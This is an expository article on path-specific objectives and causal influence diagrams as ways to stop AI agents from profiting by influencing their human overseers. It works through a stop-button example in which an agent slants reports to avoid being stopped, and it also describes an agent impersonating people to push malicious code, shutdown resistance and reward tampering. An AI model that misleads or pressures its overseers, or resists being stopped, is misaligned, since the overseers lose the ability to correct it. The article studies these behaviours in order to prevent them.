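# Path-specific objectives that keep AI agents from valuing influence on human decisions

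## How a human can keep the power to decide while an AI steers the decision

People who deploy an AI agent, a system that chooses actions to score well on some objective, usually keep the power to stop it and to approve or veto what it proposes. Suppose an operator has a reliable stop button that she can press at any time and that the agent cannot disable. The agent writes her a report that plays down what went wrong, and after reading it she lets the agent continue. She still has the same power to stop the agent, but the agent has influenced how she uses that power.

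In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. An agent in the test used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Influence on people can also be slow and undramatic. For example, content recommenders can score well by making users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their existing tastes (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022).

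An agent that maximises expected reward will use anything that raises it, including a person's beliefs and preferences. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives as a remedy. These score each action as if it could not change the person's decision, so the agent gains no reward by changing it. The name refers to the causal paths along which an action's effects still count. A designer could instead penalise bad influence in the reward, but someone would then have to specify which preferences a user ought to have.

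Researchers use different models to study whether the operator can stop the agent and whether the agent gains by talking her out of stopping it.

### What the human can bring about

Statements about ability are usually written in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), designed for computer systems whose parts act independently. Older temporal logics could express that something happens on every run of a system or on at least one, but neither quite suits a part that has to share the system with others. Suppose a processor must never be locked out of a memory cell. The older logics could require only that all the processors together can always arrange its access, while ATL can require that the processor can always get access whatever the other processors do.

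An ATL formula is true or false at a state of a concurrent game structure. The structure has a set of players and a set of states, and it specifies which basic propositions hold in each state and which moves each player has there. Every player always has at least one move. In each round, all the players move at once, and their combined moves determine the next state. Turn-taking is the special case in which only one player at a time has a choice of moves. Alur and colleagues illustrate turn-taking with a railway crossing. A train outside the gate may request entry, and the gate controller may grant, deny or delay the request. The train can enter only after a grant.

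A strategy for a player is a complete plan, formally a function that takes any finite sequence of states (the history so far) and returns a move available to the player in the last state. Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023), in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*, use simpler strategies that depend only on the current state. Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, show that these suffice for ATL when the players can see the state they are in. One such strategy for the gate controller is to deny every request, which keeps the train out forever, whatever the train does.

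The stop button can be modelled the same way. In a constructed example, the two players are an AI and a human. The AI moves first. It can do its ordinary work and write a plain report, do the same work and write a slanted report, or work more carefully and write a plain report. Each choice leads to a different state, where the human can press the button or leave it alone. Pressing it leads to a state where the proposition "stopped" holds. Leaving it alone lets the AI finish.

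The formula that expresses the human's power is

⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped.

The double brackets name the player or group whose ability is being assessed, and F means "now or at some later time". The formula holds at a state if the human has a strategy that makes "stopped" true at some point, whatever the AI does. Pressing after any report is such a strategy.

Alur and colleagues explain when such formulas are true by describing a game between a protagonist, who picks the moves for the named players, and an antagonist, who picks all the others. In each round the antagonist moves second, knowing the protagonist's move. The formula is therefore true only if the human has a plan that works against anything the AI can do. If the AI also had a fourth move, cutting the wire to the button, which led to a state where the human could only look on, the formula would be false at the start, because no plan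 of hers leads to "stopped" once the wire is cut. An engineer who finds that the formula is true has ruled out this kind of sabotage.

The formula requires only that "there is a strategy" with which the human operator can secure "stopped" whatever the AI does. She moves in three possible states with two options in each, so she has eight strategies that depend only on the current state. Exactly one of them, pressing in all three states, guarantees "stopped". Because that strategy exists, the formula is true even if the operator never presses, or presses after a plain report but never after a slanted one. A slanted report makes her less likely to follow the strategy, though it would still work if she did. The formula does not specify which strategy she will follow, or why.

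Logicians explain the brackets in slightly different words, but each explanation still lets an AI steer the decision of someone who has the power to make it. For Goranko and colleagues, the brackets mean that a coalition has a collective strategy that guarantees its objective on every play the strategy allows. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) is stricter and requires that the group "can identify and execute" a strategy that enforces the outcome. An operator who has just read a reassuring report can still identify and execute the strategy of pressing the button, but she sees no reason to do so.

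The standard formula may overstate what the operator knows. Tabatabaei and Jamroga set out a variant in which a player's strategy must prescribe the same move in all states the player cannot tell apart. Suppose the operator cannot distinguish a slanted report from a plain one about the same work. She loses the strategy of pressing only after slanted reports, but she keeps the strategy of always pressing, since it prescribes the same move everywhere, and so the formula stays true. A stronger formula, which states that she can stop the agent exactly when it has slanted its report, would become false, so the variant can represent the ability she lost through the deception. But pressure and flattery can change a decision without hiding anything, and they need not change the truth of any formula about her abilities.

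*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (2025) criticises another idealisation, arguing that ATL models human decisions poorly because it assumes agents have unlimited reasoning capacity. The paper extends ATL to account for how complex a strategy is and what resources its actions use. These limits matter a lot for many tasks, but pressing a button takes hardly any reasoning, so even an operator with little patience has the ability that the simple formula describes.

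The most direct attempt to explain why players choose as they do gives them preferences. In *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025) observe that ATL and most of its relatives "abstract away from the agents' preferences" and represent only the form of the game, meaning how everyone's choices together determine the outcome. They add a preference ordering over possible futures for each agent at each state. A strategy then counts as irrational if the agent has another one that does strictly better whatever the others choose. This test is deliberately minimal, because the agent need not reason about what the others will do, and it tells us little about when an operator will press a stop button. Suppose an operator would rather stop the agent after a slanted report and let it finish after careful work. Always pressing gives the best available result if the AI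 slants its report, and never pressing gives the best available result if the AI works carefully. No other strategy beats either one in every case, so both count as rational. Predicting what she will do after a particular report requires a model of how the report affects her.

### What the human will do

A structural causal model consists of variables and a function for each one. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents whatever the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another, and together their values determine the value of every variable.

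Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a car that a driver and a driving assistant control together. Two outside factors determine whether there is an obstacle on the road and whether the driver is paying attention. The driver brakes if there is an obstacle and she is paying attention; otherwise she keeps driving. A sensor signals any obstacle to the assistant, which then brakes. A collision happens if there is an obstacle and neither of them brakes. If there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted, she keeps driving, but the assistant brakes and prevents a collision.

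In the car example, the driver can always prevent a collision by braking, so a formula about her ability is true whether or not she is looking at the road. Her function in the causal model also specifies that she will not brake when distracted. Kerkhove and colleagues, who construct a game structure from a causal model to relate the two, consider causal models less suitable than game structures for reasoning about abilities and strategies.

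Causal models can also show what would happen if someone changed part of the system. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant value x and leaves every other function alone. If an intervention sets the car's sensor to "no signal", with the same obstacle and the same distracted driver, the assistant keeps driving too and the car hits the obstacle. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Someone who sees the driver brake can infer that she was paying attention, since in this model she never brakes otherwise, but they would learn nothing about her attention by pressing the brake pedal for her.

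Because the outside factors stay as they were, the result of the intervention is a counterfactual about that particular drive: if the sensor had failed, there would have been a collision. Y_x is the value that Y would have had under do(X = x), with all the noise unchanged. Counterfactuals can also be nested, so that one variable keeps the value it would have had under a different action. An example is the score an agent would have received with a slanted report if the operator had made the decision she would have made after a plain one.

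### The running example in numbers

The stop-button example has three variables. A is the agent's choice among the plain report, the slanted report and careful work with a plain report. H is the human's decision to stop the agent or let it continue. R is the agent's reward. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The human stops the agent with probability 0.5 after the plain report, 0.1 after the slanted report and 0.3 after careful work. These probabilities come from a noise term N, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 and crudely measures how easy-going the human is that day. After the plain report, she stops the agent if N is at most 5. The threshold is 1 after the slanted report and 3 after careful work.

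This rule answers the question that the ATL formula left open. If N is 1, the operator presses in all three cases, which is the only strategy that guarantees "stopped". If N is 2 or 3, she presses unless the report is slanted. If N is 4 or 5, she presses only after the plain report on ordinary work. On the other five days in ten, she does not press at all. She could follow the guaranteed strategy every day but does so on one day in ten.

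N also determines what she would have done on a particular day if the report had been different. She stops the agent after a plain report when N is between 1 and 5. For four of those five values, she would have let it continue if the report had been slanted. This figure assumes that a single number determines her reaction to all three reports. Other rules, such as drawing a new random number for each report, would give the same three probabilities but a different figure. The agent's expected rewards depend only on the probabilities.

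If the agent continues, it receives 10 for ordinary work, whichever report it gave, and 12 for careful work. If the human stops it, it receives 0. Slanting the report subtracts 1 from the agent's total and careful work subtracts 0.5, whether or not the human stops it.

| Agent's choice | Chance that the human stops it | Reward if it continues | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 |
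| Slanted report | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Careful work, plain report | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.7 × 12 − 0.5 = 7.9 |

An ordinary agent, which maximises expected reward, slants the report. Slanting leaves the reward for the work at 10, but it subtracts 1 from the agent's expected reward and adds 4, all of which comes from the operator stopping the agent less often. Careful work also makes her less likely to press the button, but it raises the reward for the work from 10 to 12.

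To deter slanting with a fine, the designer would need to recognise a slanted report and know how much the slant influences the operator. In this table, slanting earns only 0.1 more than careful work, so a fine of 0.2 would be enough. But if the slant cut the chance of a stop to 0.05 instead of 0.1, slanting would earn 8.5 before the fine and 8.3 after it, and the agent would again prefer it to careful work.

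The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F stopped remains true throughout. Changing the probabilities cannot affect it, because they are not part of the game structure. It would still hold if the slanted report worked on every operator every time. The formula also implies that the AI has no strategy that guarantees it will be left to finish, even though it finishes nine times in ten.

What the human can do is therefore a separate question from what the agent has reason to do. The first depends on the moves open to each player and where they lead. The second depends on whether the agent can increase its expected reward by influencing the human's decision, which researchers call an instrumental control incentive. The same change can weaken the human's power and remove the agent's reason to mislead her. Suppose the button is disconnected, so that the agent continues whatever the operator decides. The formula is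 now false, and the human can no longer stop the agent. The three choices now earn 10, 9 and 11.5, and the agent works carefully and reports plainly because it gains nothing by misleading her.

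## Drawing the causal diagram and finding the incentive

The stop-button example assigns a probability to each of the operator's reactions. Designers rarely know these probabilities before they deploy an agent, but they often know which variables can affect which others, and that can be enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to do this in *Agent Incentives* using a causal influence diagram, a causal graph whose nodes are divided into the agent's decisions, its utilities and everything else.

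### From a list of variables to a path

The designer first lists the agent's decisions, the utilities whose sum the agent maximises, the human decision, and any other variable that affects one of these. In the running example, the list contains only the agent's choice A, the operator's decision H and the agent's reward R.

An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is a direct cause of the second. An arrow from a variable into one of the agent's decisions means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses. Utilities have no outgoing arrows, and the arrows cannot form a loop. The operator reads the report before she decides, which gives A → H. Stopping the agent sets its reward for the work to 0, which gives H → R. The quality of the work also affects the reward directly, and slanting directly reduces it, which gives A → R.

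The designer then follows the arrows forward from the agent's decision. If a route passes through H and ends at a utility, the agent may have an incentive to influence the human. In the example there is such a route:

A → H → R

The direct arrow A → R bypasses the operator, so it gives the agent no reason to influence her.

The route has to start at the agent's decision. Suppose the operator's workload also affects whether she presses the button. The agent would benefit if she were busier, but if it cannot change her workload, it has no incentive to control it. An earlier definition counted such cases as incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition would give a chess program an incentive to control its opponent's immediate resignation even if no move could bring that about.

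Everitt and colleagues apply the procedure to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so there is a path from posts through opinions to clicks. The recommender could make clicks more predictable by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

### Calculating the incentive

With numbers available, the designer can calculate the incentive itself. Write R_{H_a} for the reward the agent would get if it acted as it actually does, but the human decided as she would have after action a. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H if, for every optimal policy,

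E[R_{H_a}] ≠ E[R].

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. Both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes before it acts. Carey and colleagues make explicit that they need to differ for only one alternative action a.

In the running example, the optimal action is to slant the report, which gives an expected reward of 8. If the agent still slants the report and loses 1 for slanting it, but the operator decides as she would have after a plain report, she stops the agent with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Since this is different from 8, the agent has an incentive to influence her decision, and half of its expected reward depends on changing it.

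The difference of 4 comes from the four days in ten when the slant changes her decision. On each of those days the agent gets 9 with her actual decision and −1 with the substituted one.

An incentive on H does not imply that the agent will mislead anyone. If slanting the report reduced the agent's reward by 2 instead of 1, slanting would earn 7 and careful work would be the best choice at 7.9. The incentive would remain, because careful work also makes the operator less likely to stop the agent. If she decided as she would after a plain report on ordinary work, careful work would earn only 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 = 5.5.

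*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a test of intent to separate these cases. Under this test, an agent chooses an action in order to influence a variable if, without that influence, the action would no longer do better than an alternative. In the original example, slanting without its influence on the operator earns 4, less than the 5 for a plain report on ordinary work, so the agent slants in order to influence her. When the penalty for slanting is 2, careful work without its influence on her earns 5.5, which is still more than 5, so the better work alone is reason enough to prefer it to ordinary work.

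### What the presence or absence of a path establishes

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram contains the incentive.

If no path runs through H, the agent has no incentive on H, whatever the numbers are. Either the agent's action cannot affect H, so the human decides the same way after every action, or H cannot affect any utility, so substituting a different decision leaves the reward unchanged. The disconnected button is an example of the second case.

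For the other direction, one model with the incentive is enough. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The agent earns 1 if it chooses 1, but earns 0 if H instead takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0.

Other models with the same graph may contain no incentive. Suppose the operator ignores the report and stops the agent on half of all days. The three choices then earn 5, 4 and 5.5, so the agent works carefully, and replacing her decision with the one she would have made after a different action changes nothing. A designer who does not know that she ignores the report would still draw A → H and find a path.

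How often a path comes with a real incentive is an open question. Statisticians have shown that variables connected in a causal graph (technically, d-connected) are dependent in almost every model with that graph. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues expected that this result could be adapted to incentives, but five years later Carey still listed the question as unresolved. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a path worth 4 points looks the same as one worth 0.01.

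The analysis also assumes that the agent chooses optimally. A poorly trained agent might never discover that slanting works, and one with false beliefs about the operator might try to influence her when it gains nothing.

### The human as part of the environment or as a second player

In the running example, H is a chance node, so the operator responds to each report with fixed probabilities. This assumption is reasonable over a short period, but over a longer one she may learn how the agent behaves and change her habits.

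Suppose an audit reveals that the agent slants its reports. The operator starts to check the logs whenever a report looks too good, and stops the agent after a slanted report with probability 0.6. Slanting then earns 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so an agent retrained at that point would work carefully. If the operator later relaxes, slanting may again earn more than careful work. A model that holds the operator's response fixed leaves out this mutual adjustment.

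*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) models such situations as structural causal games, which have decisions and utilities for several agents. H then becomes the operator's decision, and she has her own utility. The paper also adds a second layer of nodes, with one for the rule behind each decision and one for the parameters behind every other variable. Arrows in this layer show which rules depend on which others. An arrow from the agent's rule to the operator's rule means that she adapts to how the agent has learned to behave.

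The extra layer can expose influence that the original diagram leaves out. Suppose an operator makes her decision at the start of her shift, before there is any report, based on published tests of the agent. No individual action affects her decision, so there is no arrow A → H. But if she knows the agent's policy and responds to it, a different policy could change her decision. Carey warns that incentives may arise this way even where the single-agent criterion rules them out. Assuming that the human is strategic can also help the designer, because it limits how the human can respond and may rule out an incentive that the single-agent criterion leaves open.

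Those benefits depend on an assumption about how people choose. One such assumption is that they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own decision rule. Since a game may have several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues allow questions about all of them, such as whether an intervention raises an agent's payoff in every equilibrium. A tired operator's past behaviour may predict whether she will press a stop button better than any equilibrium does.

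### How much detail to include

A single arrow from A to H can represent several kinds of influence. The report may change what the operator believes about the work, improve her mood, or, if it is long, tire her out. Giving beliefs, mood and fatigue their own nodes lets the designer check each route separately. This matters because a designer may want accurate information to change the operator's beliefs while removing any reward for tiring her. Carey extends the criterion to sets of variables, so that a set admits an incentive if a path from the decision to a utility passes through any member.

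The diagram needs separate nodes for the operator's decision, her access to the stop button, and whether the agent stops. An agent that locks her out changes whether her decision takes effect, though she may still decide to stop it. If a single node covers decision, access, and outcome, the designer cannot tell whether a path represents persuasion or sabotage.

The diagram for an agent that acts repeatedly needs more than one decision node. An honest report in the first week may build trust that makes a slanted report more effective in the second, so the designer also has to follow paths from the first report to the second week's decision. Everitt and colleagues note that a single node can represent the agent's choice of a whole policy, which is simpler but does not show the step at which the incentive arises.

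Carey treats the decisions separately and uses a combination lock with the code 9, 9 to illustrate the difficulty. The agent sets one digit and then the other, and earns 1 if both are right. It has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is 9, but not if the first is 8, because the lock will then stay shut anyway. An incentive at one decision can therefore depend on the policy at another. The designer can still use the single-decision criterion to rule incentives out by picking one decision, treating all the others as chance nodes, and looking for a path. If there is none, the agent has no incentive at that decision under any policy for the others.

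The choice of utility node can also change the answer. Many agents use Q-learning, which means they learn to estimate the reward of each action and then take the action with the highest estimate. Carey draws the same Q-learner in two ways. With the actual reward as the utility, there is a path through the future state of the world, so the agent may have an incentive to influence that state. With the agent's own estimate as the utility, the path disappears, although the physical system is identical. In the running example, the second diagram would hide the operator completely, because the estimates of 5, 8 and 7.9 already include her reactions. To find out what training encourages, a designer should use the reward that training is based on as the utility.

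### Errors that hide a path

Because the criterion is conclusive only when there is no path, the most dangerous errors are those that hide one.

**A missing arrow.** Everitt and colleagues consider a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. If its answers had no effect on events, the diagram would be

answer → reward ← world state

But people read the answers and act on them. A respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy may scare off investors and so cause the bankruptcy. The diagram therefore needs another arrow, which creates the path

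answer → world state → reward

The system may then have an incentive to make its predictions come true.

**A node that is too coarse.** Suppose a designer represents a user's opinions with one node. The recommender observes the opinions before it chooses posts, and they also affect clicks:

opinions → posts → clicks, and opinions → clicks

The designer cannot add an arrow from posts back to opinions, because that would create a loop. The diagram therefore has no path from posts through opinions to clicks. Splitting the node by time solves the problem, as in the diagram that Everitt and colleagues use:

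original opinions → posts → influenced opinions → clicks

**An unmodelled channel.** Imagine an operator who never sees the agent's report and relies on a log from a separate program. The designer draws

A → R ← H ← log

and finds no path from A to H. But the agent also manages the operator's calendar, and it can schedule her review for the end of a long shift:

A → review time → fatigue → H → R

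Nobody thought to include the calendar in the diagram. Software can contain stranger channels. Everitt and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a particular sequence of moves made the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code. An agent could in principle use such a flaw to rewrite its own reward.

When in doubt, it is safer to draw the arrow, because an unnecessary arrow does much less harm than a missing one. At worst, it leads the designer to investigate an incentive that does not exist. Everitt and colleagues also suggest repeating the analysis for several plausible graphs, which takes little time. A fixed graph is poorly suited to actions that change the causal structure itself, and for those cases they consider decision trees more flexible, though less compact. For an agent with broad access to email, calendars and code, a careful designer may draw a path through almost every human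 decision. The diagram then rules out very little, but it still shows which paths the designer has to address in the objective.

### Tools for building diagrams

Large diagrams are easier to check in parts. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines models that can be joined together or taken apart. A part may have open inputs, which are variables that don't yet have an equation or probability distribution. A model can also repeat over time. A designer could build one part for the operator's working day and another for the agent, then connect them through the report. The paper's examples come from economics, such as how much a consumer should save, and Benthall and Lujan are developing software for the method called scikit-agent. The framework so far covers only one decision-maker, so representing an operator who adapts strategically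 would require a different model.

Language models can suggest what to put in a diagram. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Democritus, a system that prompts a language model for short statements of the form "X causes Y" in domains from influencer marketing to archaeology. It then assembles the statements into graphs that people can inspect. A designer could use the same approach to collect possible influences on an operator, and might find the calendar among them. Someone still has to check the statements, because the language model may be wrong about what causes what.

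Observations can help check the diagram, up to a point. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark for teams of AI agents that compete in Minecraft, includes an agent design in which a language model drafts a causal graph from the game's description and code, then updates it after each episode. The agents cannot test every relation by intervening, so the updates rely on correlations. Relying on correlations would be risky with a human operator. If she rarely stops the agent on quiet days, and the agent also writes its most cheerful reports on those days, the updated graph could show that cheerful reports reassure her even if she ignores them.

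*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to have language models draw causal influence diagrams. Before starting a task, an agent builds a diagram of its own decision using functions based on PyCID, an open-source library for such diagrams. The agent's prompt then includes the diagram, which the agent can revise as it works.

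Hahm and colleagues tested whether this made agents behave more safely. On RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases involving risky code, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 46.9% of the time, compared with 30.8% under an existing safety prompt. Harmful code had its intended effect in 41.8% of cases instead of 54.2%. The gains were smaller on AgentHarm, a benchmark of explicitly harmful tasks. On harmless phone tasks, some agents completed up to 14% less than the baselines, mainly because they asked for consent before reading messages.

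These results measure the agents' behaviour, and an agent may behave more cautiously even if its diagram is wrong. The method's automatic check looks for structural faults such as loops and disconnected parts. The diagram A → R ← H has neither, so it would pass, even though it lacks the arrow from the report to the operator's decision. Drafts from language models are therefore more useful for finding arrows to add than for deciding that one can be removed.

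## Writing an objective that ignores influence on the human

The agent's choice affects its reward by two routes. The designer wants to keep the direct route, A → R, because better work should earn more, but wants the agent to earn nothing through A → H → R, where its choice influences the operator's decision. H has to stay in the model because the operator still decides whether the agent finishes, so the objective must include her decision but leave out the agent's effect on it.

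### Effects along chosen arrows

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a similar problem in medicine. A drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. To isolate the drug's own effect, a researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and measure what Pearl calls a controlled effect. Another option is the natural direct effect, which is the effect the drug would have if each patient took only as much aspirin as he would without the drug.

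Holding a variable at a chosen value can give a different result from holding it at the value it would have had without the treatment. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug helps him if the researcher fixes his aspirin intake at a normal dose, but it does nothing if the researcher fixes it at zero, the amount he would take without the drug.

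For the stop button, a controlled effect would assume one fixed decision, such as always letting the agent continue. A natural effect assumes whatever the operator would have decided that day after some default action. Pearl gives a similar commercial example, in which a firm considering hiding a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would earn if the competitor did not react to it.

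Write a for the new action, ā for the default action, Z for the variables in between and Y for the outcome. The natural direct effect is

Y_{a, Z_ā} − Y_ā.

The first term is a nested counterfactual: the outcome of the new action, with Z as it would have been after the default.

Fixing a whole variable can remove effects the designer wants to keep. Suppose the designer gives the quality of the agent's work its own node, Q. Better work raises the reward directly (A → Q → R), and it also makes the operator less likely to press the button (A → Q → H → R). The designer wants to count only the direct gain, but setting Q to its default value would remove both effects.

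Pearl solves this by selecting arrows instead of variables. Each variable keeps its function and its noise term, but the inputs to the function may come from different actions. The function receives the values that follow from the new action along the arrows the designer keeps, and the values that would have followed from the default action along the others. In the example, the function for R receives the new quality of the work, while the function for H receives the default quality. The path-specific effect is the outcome of the new action in this modified model, minus the outcome of the default action.

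Cutting an arrow into H removes one influence on H and keeps the others, whereas setting H to a constant removes them all. Pearl points out that patients taking a drug without the headache side effect would still get headaches for other reasons. Likewise, an operator has reasons to stop an agent that are unrelated to its latest report, and these remain in the modified model.

### From an effect to an objective

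Farquhar and colleagues turn Pearl's measure into an objective for an agent to maximise. They divide the agent's environment into a robust state S and a delicate state Z. A part of the environment is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values of Z, as with a person's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. If Z is the code that computes the reward, an agent that alters the code can also remove the penalty for altering it. Deliberate influence on a market price may be illegal. Designers may also leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. This last reason applies well to the stop button, because the operator is there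 to check the agent, and a reward for some preferred number of stops would give the agent a stake in the result of that check.

Leaving Z out of the reward function does not remove the incentive to influence it. A reward that depends only on finished work still creates an incentive to improve the operator's opinion of the agent if she decides whether the work gets finished.

To define the path-specific objective for an action a, the designer needs a default action ā, a set of arrows to keep, and a policy π for the agent's later actions. The policy is needed because the value of a depends on what the agent does later. It fills in the later actions with what the agent currently expects to do, which leaves a diagram with a single decision. The objective is then the path-specific effect on total reward of taking a instead of ā, along the kept arrows.

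Farquhar and colleagues prove a result, their Proposition 1, that makes this easier to use. Remove every arrow that leads into the future delicate state from the agent's actions or from the robust state. Up to a constant, the objective is then

U_{π, Z_ā, a}.

This is the total reward U if the agent takes action a and then follows π, while the delicate state takes the values it would have had after ā. For the stop button, it is the reward if the agent makes its actual choice but the operator makes the decision they would have made after the default choice.

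The proof has two steps. First, the cuts leave no directed path from the agent's action to Z, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on Z. Second, every function that takes Z as an input now receives Z's default value, Z_ā. The total effect of a in the modified model is therefore the reward for a with Z at that value, minus the reward for the default action. The subtracted term is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which one scores best. The cuts must include the arrows from S as well as those from the actions, because otherwise the agent could still influence Z in two steps, as in A → Q → H.

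The incentive is absent only from the modified model. In the real environment, the agent's action still affects the operator, and her decision still affects the reward. But an agent that maximises the path-specific objective chooses exactly as a reward maximiser would in the modified model, so Farquhar and colleagues use that model to work out the agent's incentives. They add that the agent may still affect Z systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Whether this is safe depends on how stable Z is.

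### The running example with a plain report as default

If the default is ordinary work with a plain report, the operator stops the agent with probability 0.5, and the objective uses that probability for all three choices.

| Agent's choice | Path-specific score | Real chance of a stop | Real expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Slanted report | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.1 | 8 |
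| Careful work, plain report | 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 0.3 | 7.9 |

The agent now works carefully and reports plainly. Slanting the report still lowers the score by 1, and nothing about it raises the score anymore. Slanting would score 4 even if it persuaded the operator every time, so the designer doesn't have to know how persuasive a slanted report is, as they would to set a fine. The designer does need to know how the operator responds to the default.

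The real chance of a stop still falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Real earnings and the path-specific score differ on the two days in ten when N, the number that measures how easy-going she is, is 4 or 5. On those days she lets the careful agent continue and it earns 11.5, but its path-specific score is −0.5 because she would have stopped it after the default. Careful work comes out 0.5 ahead without any credit for those days.

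An observer could not tell from the stop rate alone that the agent's motives had changed, because both the ordinary agent and the path-specific one are stopped less often than the default would be. The ordinary agent chooses slanting because it reduces stops, while the path-specific agent would choose careful work even if that did not reduce them.

### An agent that exploits its own accidents

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route always works, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, so the reward is small. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

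| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An agent that maximises ordinary reward barges, then takes the short way and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person stayed where they are now. While the person is on the path, it gives the short way a value of zero, even if it has just barged, so it takes the long way and gets a reward of 1.

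In a world this simple, the designers could penalise barging. Farquhar and colleagues use such a penalty, 11 points per barge, to check the results, but they assume that nobody could write one for a truly delicate state. They also test an error-prone (epsilon-greedy) agent, which has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step.

| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected reward with barging penalty |
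|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no mistakes | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, epsilon-greedy | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent without mistakes gives up nine-tenths of the available reward. This is intended, since the reward leaves out part of what the designers care about. When the penalty is included, this agent does best of the three.

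The epsilon-greedy agent earns more than 1 because it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Its two returns differ by 0.53, which corresponds to an 11-point penalty in roughly one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues consider taking the short way after such an accident desirable in many cases, because the harm has already happened and the long way would not undo it.

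The agent can benefit from the accident because the objective resets the person's assumed position at each decision. That position is "path" before the agent barges and "river" afterwards, because the person is then in the river. The agent therefore ranks the same later actions differently at different times. At the first step, with the person assumed to stay on the path, barging and then taking the long way earns 1, and barging and then taking the short way earns nothing. At the second step, the short way earns 10 and the long way still earns 1. No single utility function over whole episodes produces both rankings.

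An agent with this objective will not deliberately mislead its human operator to gain trust, but it will use trust it gained by misleading her accidentally. Suppose the agent slants one report by accident, and the operator trusts it so much the following week that she would stop it with probability only 0.2 after a plain report. The scores for that week are 8, 7 and 9.1, so the agent goes back to careful work and plain reports. But it has no reason to correct her false impression. A note admitting the slant would matter only by changing her decision, and the objective ignores that effect. If writing the note lowers its score even slightly, the agent does better not to send it.

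### Utility indifference

Path-specific objectives developed partly from earlier attempts to build an agent that does not care whether someone presses its stop button. A simple approach is to reward the agent for being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows that if this reward is too small, the agent will give up some other reward to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent will do the same to cause the press, and might even deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing.

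In the running example, let the agent receive c instead of 0 when the operator stops it. The three choices then earn 5 + 0.5c, 8 + 0.1c and 7.9 + 0.3c. If c is below 0.5, the agent slants its report. If c is above 14.5, it goes back to ordinary work with a plain report, because that gives it the best chance of being stopped. To find the safe range, the designer would need to know how the operator reacts to every choice.

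Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a payment that adjusts itself. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator who will destroy it at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives or of the person. Armstrong's remedy modifies its utility function around an event X that triggers the explosion. For each history leading up to X, the AI receives a correction in the worlds where X happens:

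utility without X − utility with X,

where both terms are expected values given that history. After the correction, the two outcomes are worth the same on average. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on how likely X is, so it gains nothing by changing that probability. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he uses an indifferent agent for a related problem, where an agent that learns its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it.

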